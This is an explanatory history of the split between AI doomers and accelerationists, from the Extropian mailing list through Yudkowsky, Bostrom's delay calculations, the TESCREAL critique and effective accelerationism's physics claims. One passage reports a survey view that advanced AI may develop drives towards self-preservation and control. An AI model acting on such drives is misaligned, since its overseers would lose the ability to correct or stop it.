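# Accelerationists, Doomers and the Splits in the AI Risk Community: A History from the Extropians to December 2026

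## Who the camps are and what they disagree about

"Doomer" and "accelerationist" are the two best-known labels in a public dispute over how fast companies should build advanced artificial intelligence and how tightly governments should restrain them. A doomer thinks AI may well cause human extinction. An accelerationist wants companies to build AI faster and with little regulation. (Some far-right extremists use the same word in an unrelated sense, for someone who wants to hasten the collapse of society through violence.) The dispute began on mailing lists in the 1990s, among a few transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. It reached the general public after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and by 2026 the sides were paying for election campaigns and competing for influence in the White House.

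People often use "accelerationist" and "doomer" as insults, though some adopt the labels willingly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both as examples of name-calling in an increasingly tribal debate. The labels also leave out many participants. A researcher who studies racial bias in facial recognition, or a conservative who fears what chatbots do to children, may have strong views on AI law but fit neither label.

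### The basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Other writers define it differently. Field asked people to think of AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, so two forecasts of "AGI" may be about different things. Superintelligence is more capable still, far outperforming the best humans at nearly everything.

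Alignment is the tendency of an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Bengio and colleagues add that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Much of the political quarrel is about whose intentions the system should follow, since it could be perfectly aligned with a company that the public does not trust.

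An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, for instance by leaving people alive but with no power over their future. "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% for Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and about 50% for Hinton. The gap between Hinton's two figures is a reason to treat these numbers with caution. Many people give no time frame, and "doom" may mean extinction, some wider catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so a p(doom) is a rough guide to how worried someone is but a poor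 measurement of the danger.

### The camps

Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is the most prominent accelerationist. In a June 2023 essay of about 7,000 words, he called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created (Shin, 2023). His firm's summary, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, adds that the free market should decide AI's future (Andreessen and Casado, 2023). The camp includes effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that treats faster technological growth as a moral good, and the tech right, a group of investors and founders allied with the Republican Party.

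AI optimists often end up on the same side as Andreessen, but their case is technical. They argue that advanced AI will probably be easy to align and that extinction is unlikely. LeCun is one example. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, puts him in the accelerationists' camp, but someone can expect engineers to solve alignment without believing that growth is sacred or regulation is theft.

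The AI risk community, or AI safety community, works on the danger that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe people out. Much of the community's money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. People in the AI risk community disagree sharply about what to do. AFP's guide names Amodei as the leading doomer inside the industry, and his company builds some of the most capable models.

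AI ethics is a tradition of research and advocacy about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Its best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google until her disputed dismissal in 2020. The quarrel between AI ethicists and safety researchers over whose concerns deserve attention became bitter in 2023.

The populists, the last camp to emerge, object above all to who controls AI and who pays for it. Senator Bernie Sanders represents their left wing and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, their right. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the American right between technology libertarians such as Andreessen and nationalists such as Bannon. It is unclear who speaks for the nationalists. The organisation Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but a source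 told Axios that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

Writers divide the community differently, depending largely on which disagreement they care about. AFP describes two camps and a cautious middle, Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes five camps, and Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) describes six. Justen discloses that a major funder of AI safety work also funds his employer.

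### Four separate questions

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the AI risk community argues, was an early attempt to explain the confusion. It sorts experts into doomers, boosters and "realists", who worry about what powerful people will do with AI. The post argues that on almost every issue, two of the three groups join against the third. Doomers and realists agree that AI is dangerous and that boosters play down the danger. Realists and boosters agree that talk of extinction is a distraction. Boosters and doomers agree that AI is advancing very fast and that realists refuse to see it.

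The post's example is the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and their arguments fitted together. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion but shared no other common ground. LeCun described the dangers as technical problems that engineers could solve, while Mitchell doubted that AI could pose such a threat in the near term and thought lost jobs and disinformation more pressing. The security expert Bruce Schneier also counted three camps, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*.

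Three camps describe the debate better than two, but readers of the LessWrong post soon found people who did not fit. One commenter pointed out that Bengio worries about both extinction and the abuse of power, while Yudkowsky seems fairly relaxed about the abuse of power. The heads of the big laboratories take extinction seriously and build the technology anyway. The same commenter thought that Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree on how hard the danger is to prevent. The "realist" camp is also an awkward grouping because it puts Gebru, who fears American technology companies, with conservatives who fear China. It is easier to treat each question separately and record each person's answers.

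The first disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and how soon. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the claim that existing methods can produce AGI, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. On this point, the worriers are closer to the accelerationists than to their own colleagues. These averages are uncertain because only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of those were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship. Field also warned that such results become outdated within a few years, and AI has advanced a lot since the survey.

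Field found two clusters of belief about the danger of AI. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. People in the first group knew less about the theory of AI safety, and Field concludes that better explanation would help. That may be right, but the data would look the same if people read the theory because they were already worried. The worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. The clusters overlap somewhat, as 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have agreed with both.

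The question of who should control AI divides people differently from the other two. Accelerationists want competing companies and open-source programmers to control it, and fear that government will use safety as a pretext for power. Gebru and the populists see those same companies as the problem. Much of the AI risk community treats ownership as secondary because it thinks nobody will control a misaligned superintelligence. One reader of the LessWrong post concluded that because much alignment research aims to make AI controllable, its success would strengthen whoever already holds power.

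People's views on whether government should act now depend partly on their answers to the other questions and partly on how they handle uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof may act only after the harm has occurred. Two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about whether to act early or wait.

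The table shows where each camp tends to stand. Individuals stray from it constantly.

| Question | Camps that tend to say yes | Camps that tend to say no, or to think it secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon match or surpass people at most mental work? | AI risk community, accelerationists, many AI optimists | AI ethics |
| Is human extinction or disempowerment a serious danger? | AI risk community, some populists | Accelerationists, AI optimists, AI ethics |
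| Is corporate control of AI the main problem? | AI ethics, populists of left and right | Accelerationists, AI optimists, much of the AI risk community |
| Should government impose new rules on AI companies now? | AI risk community, AI ethics, populists of left and right | Accelerationists, most AI optimists |

Each row of the table divides the camps differently. Camps that seem like natural allies when Congress debates state laws can therefore split over extinction, without anyone having changed their mind. The populists have no settled answer to the question in the first row.

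### The policy tools

"Regulation" covers several quite different instruments, and most of the fights concern one of these six:

- Transparency rules make developers publish information, such as their safety plans or what data they used for training.
- Liability rules let people sue a developer for harm that its AI causes, or make such suits easier to win.
- Licensing forbids a company to train or release certain models until a government agency grants permission.
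- Audits are formal checks, by the company's own staff or by outsiders, of whether it follows the relevant standards.
- Preemption is a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. It may put a national standard in their place, or nothing.
- A pause stops the development of models above some level of power. The best-known proposal, an open letter of 2023, asked for six months.

Accelerationists oppose most of the list and campaign for preemption. Their opponents disagree about how far the measures should go. Some in the AI risk community would settle for transparency and audits, while Yudkowsky said the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter was nowhere near enough.

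### Coalitions, bootleggers and Baptists

Groups with different beliefs can form a coalition to support or oppose a single bill, but they are less likely than people who share a belief to agree on the next one. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Justen counts Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul among the moratorium's opponents, alongside Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren. They had no common theory of AI. The populist right worried about jobs, children and religious values, and the left about corporate power. Progressives and libertarian Republicans are similarly unlikely to write an economic programme together, but Axios reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus in the House of Representatives, has looked to libertarian Republicans for help on surveillance.

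Shared words are an even weaker sign of agreement. Justen notes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", but some use the phrase to argue for strict controls on chip exports and others to argue for selling chips freely. Gage makes a similar complaint about the 2026 election campaigns. A public tracker of political money labeled as "pro-safety" both groups that Anthropic helped fund and groups that wanted to make it politically damaging to take AI companies' money.

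The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of such alliances in 1983, while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he wrote that Baptists support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. In 1999, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argued that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups, one to supply the moral case and the other the money. The bootleggers care about the details of the law and would never back a ban on *drinking* on Sundays. Yandle also applied the idea to the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal celebrated the law.

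Andreessen applied the theory to AI in 2023. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, quotes him as saying that large AI companies want "a government-protected cartel", with compliance costs that startups and open-source projects cannot bear. A spokesperson for a16z declined to say which companies he meant. David Sacks named Anthropic while he was the White House's "AI czar". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner quotes him accusing the company of using "fearmongering" to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

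The charge applies equally well to opponents of regulation. Yandle observed that regulation relieves some people and burdens others, and that removing it reverses the two. Deregulation can also have Baptists, who speak sincerely of cures and abundance, and bootleggers, who hold shares in AI startups. Andreessen invests in the companies he wants to free from regulation, and he sat on Meta's board when he warned about big companies.

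None of this settles whether a rule is good. The Baptists may be right about drink even though the bootleggers profit, and Anthropic would gain from some regulations whether or not AI is dangerous. One person can also be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei says there is a substantial chance of catastrophe and runs a company that might benefit from barriers to entry, but that doesn't mean he is lying about the risk. R Street, a free-market think tank, grants that alliances between Baptists and bootleggers need not be cynical.

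Examining the details of a rule, as Yandle did, is more useful here than guessing at motives. A licence that costs every applicant the same would protect the incumbents, as Andreessen fears. A transparency rule that applies only to the largest developers puts the cost on the incumbents themselves, so the cartel theory doesn't easily explain why one of them would ask for it. Accelerationists reply that startups often build on models that large companies release for free, so a rule that makes those companies more cautious can hurt the small firms it exempts.

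## 1988 to 2021: both camps grow out of the same transhumanist circles

Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things from AI policy, but many of the assumptions they share come from the Extropians, a small Californian movement. Max More, a British philosopher, and Tom Bell, later a law professor, started the journal *Extropy* in 1988. They meant the word as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. An email list followed in 1991, and many of the people in this history argued on it over the next decade.

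The Extropians hoped for machines smarter than people, an end to ageing, and "uploading", or copying a person's mind into a computer. Some arranged to have their bodies frozen at death in case later doctors could revive them. Their politics were mostly libertarian. More's early statements of principle included "spontaneous order", the idea that free people and markets organise themselves better than planners can. Extropians called their opponents "doomsayers" well before the quarrel over AI. An adherent's web page, *Extropianism*, describes the movement as a response to doomsayers such as Thomas Malthus, who predicted in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply.

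Not everyone in these circles was a libertarian. In a 2007 exchange on the blog Amor Mundi, a transhumanist who worried about AI complained that libertarian ideologues were "frustrating and prevalent" in the movement and disowned their politics.

Fear of AI is as old as hope for it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. "Shortly after, the human era will be ended," he added, and asked whether people could steer events so as to survive. Vinge's "singularity" is the point after which nobody can predict history, because something smarter than people is making it.

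### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky at first saw only hope in the singularity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, written in September 1998, he recalled reading a passage by Vinge in a library book and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In November 1996, at 17, he announced his first essay on the singularity to the Extropian list. The announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), gives his "Interim Meaning Of Life" as reaching the singularity as fast as possible.

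Yudkowsky's memoir *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) dates his first doubts about this outlook to 1997 or 1998. Other technophiles were saying that people could easily defend themselves against molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom. He replied that walls of diamond would not stop a nuclear weapon, and that nobody could even secure a computer network. During that argument he first noticed that humanity's survival was at stake. He kept his plan, but his new reason for it was that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology.

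In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a "seed AI" that could redesign itself until it surpassed people. These dates were deadlines for building it before nanotechnology arrived, not forecasts. He expected governments to interfere and proposed fighting any regulation of AI, or evading it if that failed. The programmers might have to move to Australia or China, or go underground and submit their code anonymously. He and his backers created the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build the seed AI.

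Yudkowsky made his clearest case for hurrying in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). He argued that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could only choose which came first. A superintelligence, unlike a weapon, could at least have a conscience. Delay would also condemn living people to die of old age. About 150,000 people were dying every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, all still alive, to go on living. He expected bans to push the research into the hands of rogue states and terrorists, and thought a law against nanotechnology would soon be extended to everything else, including AI. He wrote that even if superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating it might still be a goal that everyone could share, because dying that way seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

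An accelerationist in 2023 could have written much of this, apart from the nanotechnology. Yudkowsky gave up the conclusion because he lost confidence in one premise. "There was a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical," he wrote, and if that is true, the builders don't need to worry about the machine's goals. By the April 2001 revision he was working on what he called Friendly AI, designed to have benevolent goals, and admitted that things had become "a bit more complicated". He still opposed giving up dangerous technologies. The table of contents of his *Creating Friendly AI*, also from 2001, has a minus sign beside "relinquishment" and a plus sign beside "selective support" (Yudkowsky).

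Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the full break to around the end of 2002 and recalls realising that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." The institute, which he had set up to bring the singularity forward, came to warn people about it instead. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly make themselves smarter.

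He never gave up transhumanism. He still wanted people to live indefinitely and spread through space, and thought a badly designed AI would prevent both.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. The texts from 2000 support this, since they call a short, planetwide nanotechnology war inevitable and no such technology has appeared. That is a good reason to discount his confidence, but it is weak evidence about whether his reason for changing sides was sound. Very few people now defend the premise he dropped, that a sufficiently intelligent machine must also be kind.

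### More's proactionary principle and Land's accelerationism

More still favored rapid technological progress, and in 2004 he proposed the "proactionary principle" as an alternative to the "precautionary principle", which was gaining ground in environmental law. Under the precautionary principle, governments should restrain a technology that might do serious harm even before the science is settled. More's principle starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. He argued that regulators should judge risks by science rather than popular fear, count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and keep any measure in proportion to the likely harm.

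Drug approval is the favourite example of people who think this way. In his 2008 memoir Yudkowsky cited an estimate that the US Food and Drug Administration's long approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000, and perhaps as many as 120,000, by delaying good drugs. He still thought the technophiles were right about cases like that. A bad drug harms some of its users, doctors notice, and the regulator withdraws it. More's rule works well as long as people survive their mistakes and can learn from them. Yudkowsky came to doubt that this would be true of mistakes with superintelligence. A follower of More would answer that anyone can imagine a final catastrophe, and that regulators who act on imagination alone will ban everything.

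The word "accelerationism" came from a separate tradition. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, drew on French theory and science fiction. He described capitalism as a process with its own momentum that uses people to build machine intelligence and will eventually leave them behind. He thought no one could stop it and saw no reason to try. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised "accelerationism" in 2010 as a hostile name for this thinking. Land's essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) attacked democracy, claiming that politicians pander to the masses until nothing is left of civilisation.

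Max More wanted faster technology because he thought individuals would live longer and better, whereas Land's argument doesn't depend on any such benefit. The blog post *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, on It's Her Factory, treats Land's followers and the transhumanists as two styles of reactionary thought, the first from "continental" philosophy, which works by interpreting texts, and the second from "analytic" philosophy, which uses arguments and thought experiments. The distinction of style is accurate, but "reactionary" poorly describes the many transhumanists who were liberals or socialists. Effective accelerationists later borrowed from both traditions.

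### "Astronomical Waste" and the price of delay

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford who had also posted on the Extropian list, published the argument that best explains how people with the same hopes came to want opposite policies. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the cost of delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology each star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. Dividing one by the other gives the number of simulated people who could be alive at once:

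10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each simulated person lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom's lower estimate assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, or 10²³ people in all. Every second of delay would still mean the loss of over ten trillion potential lives.

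On its own, this argument favors building everything as fast as possible, but Bostrom also compared the loss from settling space late with the loss from never settling it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human decisions might speed up or slow down the settlement of space by years or decades. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

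A simplified version of the sum shows where such a number comes from. Suppose the good future would last *T* years and produce the same value in each of them, and that humanity has a probability *p* of reaching it. Without delay the expected value is *p* × *T*. A delay of *d* years that raises the probability by one percentage point makes it (*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

*d* = 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01)

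If humanity's future could last a billion years and the chance of surviving to reach it is 99%, raising that chance by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years. If the chance is only 50%, the same increase would justify nearly 20 million. A century of delay would lose one ten-millionth of the future, so even a minute improvement in safety would justify it. Bostrom simplified the utilitarian's duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

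One of the argument's two main assumptions is that delay increases safety. By Bostrom's own calculation, a pause that doesn't reduce the risk is a pure loss, and the calculation doesn't show whether slower AI development would be safer. In 2002, Bostrom had already proposed a more selective approach, which he called differential technological development. Nielsen (2024) describes it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer.

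The 10-million-year figure also rests on the assumption that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject that, and Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" view on which the only people who matter are those who exist or will exist anyway. If nobody then alive would live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. He called that a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, important but not overriding. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a breakthrough in their lifetimes, such as a cure for ageing, below about 1%, and a breakthrough might let them live for an enormously long time. Anyone who cares only about these people then has a reason to hurry, so that the technology arrives before they die, but must weigh the risk of their dying of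 old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day shows roughly how much this changes the answer. At that rate, 60 million people, or one per cent of six billion, die in 400 days. If superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it came, a one-point cut in the risk of extinction would be worth a delay of about 13 months. On the other view, it would be worth a delay of 10 million years. The estimate is crude because it counts every death equally and assumes that a successful AI would more or less abolish death, but the gap is far too large for better data to close.

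Bostrom returned to the question more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people now alive and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He explains in the preface that he had planned to include the impersonal view as well but left it out for length, so the paper doesn't retract the one from 2003. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still read it as accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

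The AI risk community mostly took up the second half of Bostrom's 2003 argument. He had coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by delay in expanding into space, but the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that people who cite it usually mean the loss if humanity never expands at all.

### Blogs, charity money and three laboratories

These ideas reached a wider audience through blogs. The economist Robin Hanson, another veteran of the Extropian list, started Overcoming Bias in 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it, then founded LessWrong in 2009. Readers who wanted to think more clearly came to be called rationalists, and many of them absorbed his views on AI. Hanson disagreed with those views, and in 2008 the two held a long debate online. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve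 itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected many competing systems to improve gradually, as in earlier economic revolutions.

Effective altruism, which supplied much of the money, took shape around 2010 and was at first best known for funding malaria nets. Some members then accepted a version of Bostrom's argument that effects on the far future matter enormously, a view now called longtermism. Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the largest funder of AI safety work while continuing to fund global health.

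Some of the people who took the danger most seriously decided to build AI themselves. Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand, made the case for this in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about his own folly. Legg thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, and that anyone who tried to solve it without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He concluded that a group that insisted on safety first would lose the race and have no influence on the outcome. Yudkowsky answered that making an AI friendly is part of designing it and cannot be added afterwards. Other AGI researchers kept telling him that someone else would build AGI first if he delayed, and he thought they had stopped looking at the problem itself.

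Legg founded DeepMind in London two years later with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, invested early and also helped to found two organisations that study existential risk. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, who compared building AI to "summoning the demon", started OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015, partly because he did not trust Google to control the technology alone. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues later left OpenAI, worried about its direction, and in 2021 founded Anthropic as a company devoted to safety. Tallinn led its first large funding round.

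The founders of all three companies relied on some version of an argument that Yudkowsky had made in 2000 and later abandoned, that someone will build the dangerous thing, so careful people had better build it first. Yudkowsky had been racing against nanotechnology, while the founders were racing against less careful laboratories, which eventually included one another. People in the AI risk community came to disagree over whether the founders had made the world safer or just sped up the race, and this became one of their most bitter disputes.

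### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, think this common history explains the whole dispute. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is closely related to Extropianism but puts more emphasis on merging with machines and spreading through the universe. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published by Truthdig in June 2023, Torres compared the seven to suburbs that have grown together until nobody can find the borders. In Torres's view, doomers and accelerationists both believe that advanced technology will bring a utopia among the stars, and differ only about whether AGI will get people there or kill them first. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google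 also want profits, but argues that profit alone cannot explain why companies set out to build AGI.

The full paper, which Gebru and Torres published in *First Monday* in 2024, also traces the ideas to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that the movement's racism and contempt for disabled people persist among those building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They urge researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which people can test. Torres's evidence includes the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society, and an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in the 1990s claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for the email and repudiated it in 2023. Torres maintains that he apologised for the racial slur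 in the email but not for the claim about intelligence.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that the descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their argument hard to follow. But Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share a belief in elections and free speech that would astonish a medieval peasant, yet nobody thinks the two parties have the same ideology. Brennan also objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI but don't care about transhumanism. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, two left-wing futurists who discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025),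 complain that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each philosophy.

The history supports Gebru and Torres's claim about where the two camps came from. The same few dozen people appear on the mailing list, the blogs, the charities' boards and the laboratories' early investor lists. Without their beliefs, it is hard to explain why anyone founded a company to build AGI in 2010, when most AI researchers found the idea embarrassing. The evidence on eugenics is weaker. Some prominent figures held or voiced ugly views, but connecting those views to the faults of present AI systems would require ruling out more ordinary causes, such as biased data and haste.

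Their larger claim, that the camps are versions of one ideology, doesn't fit Yudkowsky's career well. In 2000 he held nearly every belief in the bundle and wanted AI as soon as possible, with no regulation. A few years later he held the same beliefs about humanity's destiny but thought building AI might kill everyone. Since he kept the same ideals while changing his position on AI, those ideals don't explain much about which position a person will choose.

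Brennan overcorrects, though, in saying that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Bostrom's two papers show that it can. Two people may agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to hurry if one counts future generations and the other counts only the living. The philosophy matters least to those who think extinction most likely. Yudkowsky, who puts the chance above 95%, has ample reason to stop AI for the sake of the people already here. Torres, who rejects longtermism, also favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so is closer to Yudkowsky on that policy than Andreessen is.

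## 2022 to 2023: effective accelerationism, its argument and its rise

In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a new movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and invited others to join. Some of the replies quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* were friendly, but several people asked what e/acc was. The name combines effective altruism, which the founders opposed, with Land's accelerationism, which they admired. Four people signed the first newsletter that month under the names Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle.

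Jezos was really Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects. Few people knew this until the end of 2023. In a July 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Verdon said that he felt watched at work and wanted somewhere to think in public during the pandemic. He chose the name so that anyone looking for him would suspect Amazon. He also thought every AI laboratory in the Bay Area was then "a doomer lab" and that somebody should offer the opposite view. He spent his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic, an AI hardware company, working on a fuller statement of the philosophy. That statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), came out on 10 July.

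### The argument in six steps

The *Notes* are a long list of bullet points, heavy with jargon. Reduced to its main steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Matter tends to organise itself to capture energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this "dissipative adaptation": when an outside source such as sunlight keeps driving energy through a collection of matter, the matter may settle into arrangements that absorb the energy and give it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy.
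2. Life is unusually good at this, because organisms make copies of themselves and more copies use more energy. Intelligence helps them find it.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Markets direct resources to whichever of them civilisation finds useful, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land.
4. The universe therefore has a direction, towards bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy, and people should follow this "will of the universe".
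5. No central authority can steer the process well. It sees too little, relies on models simple enough for people to understand, and suppresses the variety that adaptation needs.
6. People should therefore build AI faster, leave its development to competition, and not insist that the intelligence that spreads to the stars be biological.

### Measuring progress in watts

Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations that astronomers might one day detect. A Type I civilisation commands energy on the scale of a planet, a Type II on the scale of a star and a Type III on the scale of a galaxy. Carl Sagan, the American astronomer, later turned the types into a continuous score:

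*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) ÷ 10

*P* is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Type I works out at 10¹⁶ watts, and each further type needs ten billion times as much. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, the logarithm of which is 13.3, so

*K* = (13.3 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.73

The scale is logarithmic, so moving from 0.73 to 1, the score for Type I, requires 500 times as much power as people use now. That is about nine doublings, each of which adds 0.03 to the score. Reaching Type I would take a little over three centuries if energy use grew by 2% a year, and about 65 years if it grew by 10%.

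Heat would become a problem well before the end. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10¹⁶ watts is about 20 watts per square metre, roughly five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A civilisation that released that much heat on the ground, from fusion or fuel, would overheat the planet. Verdon's answer is to move much of the computing into space, on a "Dyson swarm" of satellites around the Sun.

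The Kardashev scale also does not measure what people do with the energy. Extropic is trying to build chips that do far more computing per watt. If everyone bought them and did the same work as before, humanity's score would fall. Verdon avoids this problem by multiplying the watts that civilisation uses by the intelligence it gets from each watt. He calls the product, total intelligence, "the ultimate good". But this is a different measure from Kardashev's, and it has no agreed unit.

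### Does the physics support it?

Part of step 1 rests on a real and exact result, Crooks's fluctuation theorem. It compares the probability that a small system goes through some process with the probability that it goes through the same process backwards:

*P*(forward) ÷ *P*(reverse) = *e*^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces ten units is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and for anything as large as a breaking egg the ratio is so large that nobody ever sees the egg reassemble. The word "exponentially" comes from this ratio. But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, while Jezos and bayeslord use it to compare different futures, one with more entropy and one with less. England's equations for comparing two outcomes contain other terms, including how easily the system can reach each of them. The *Notes*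 also cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which treats three separate results as one.

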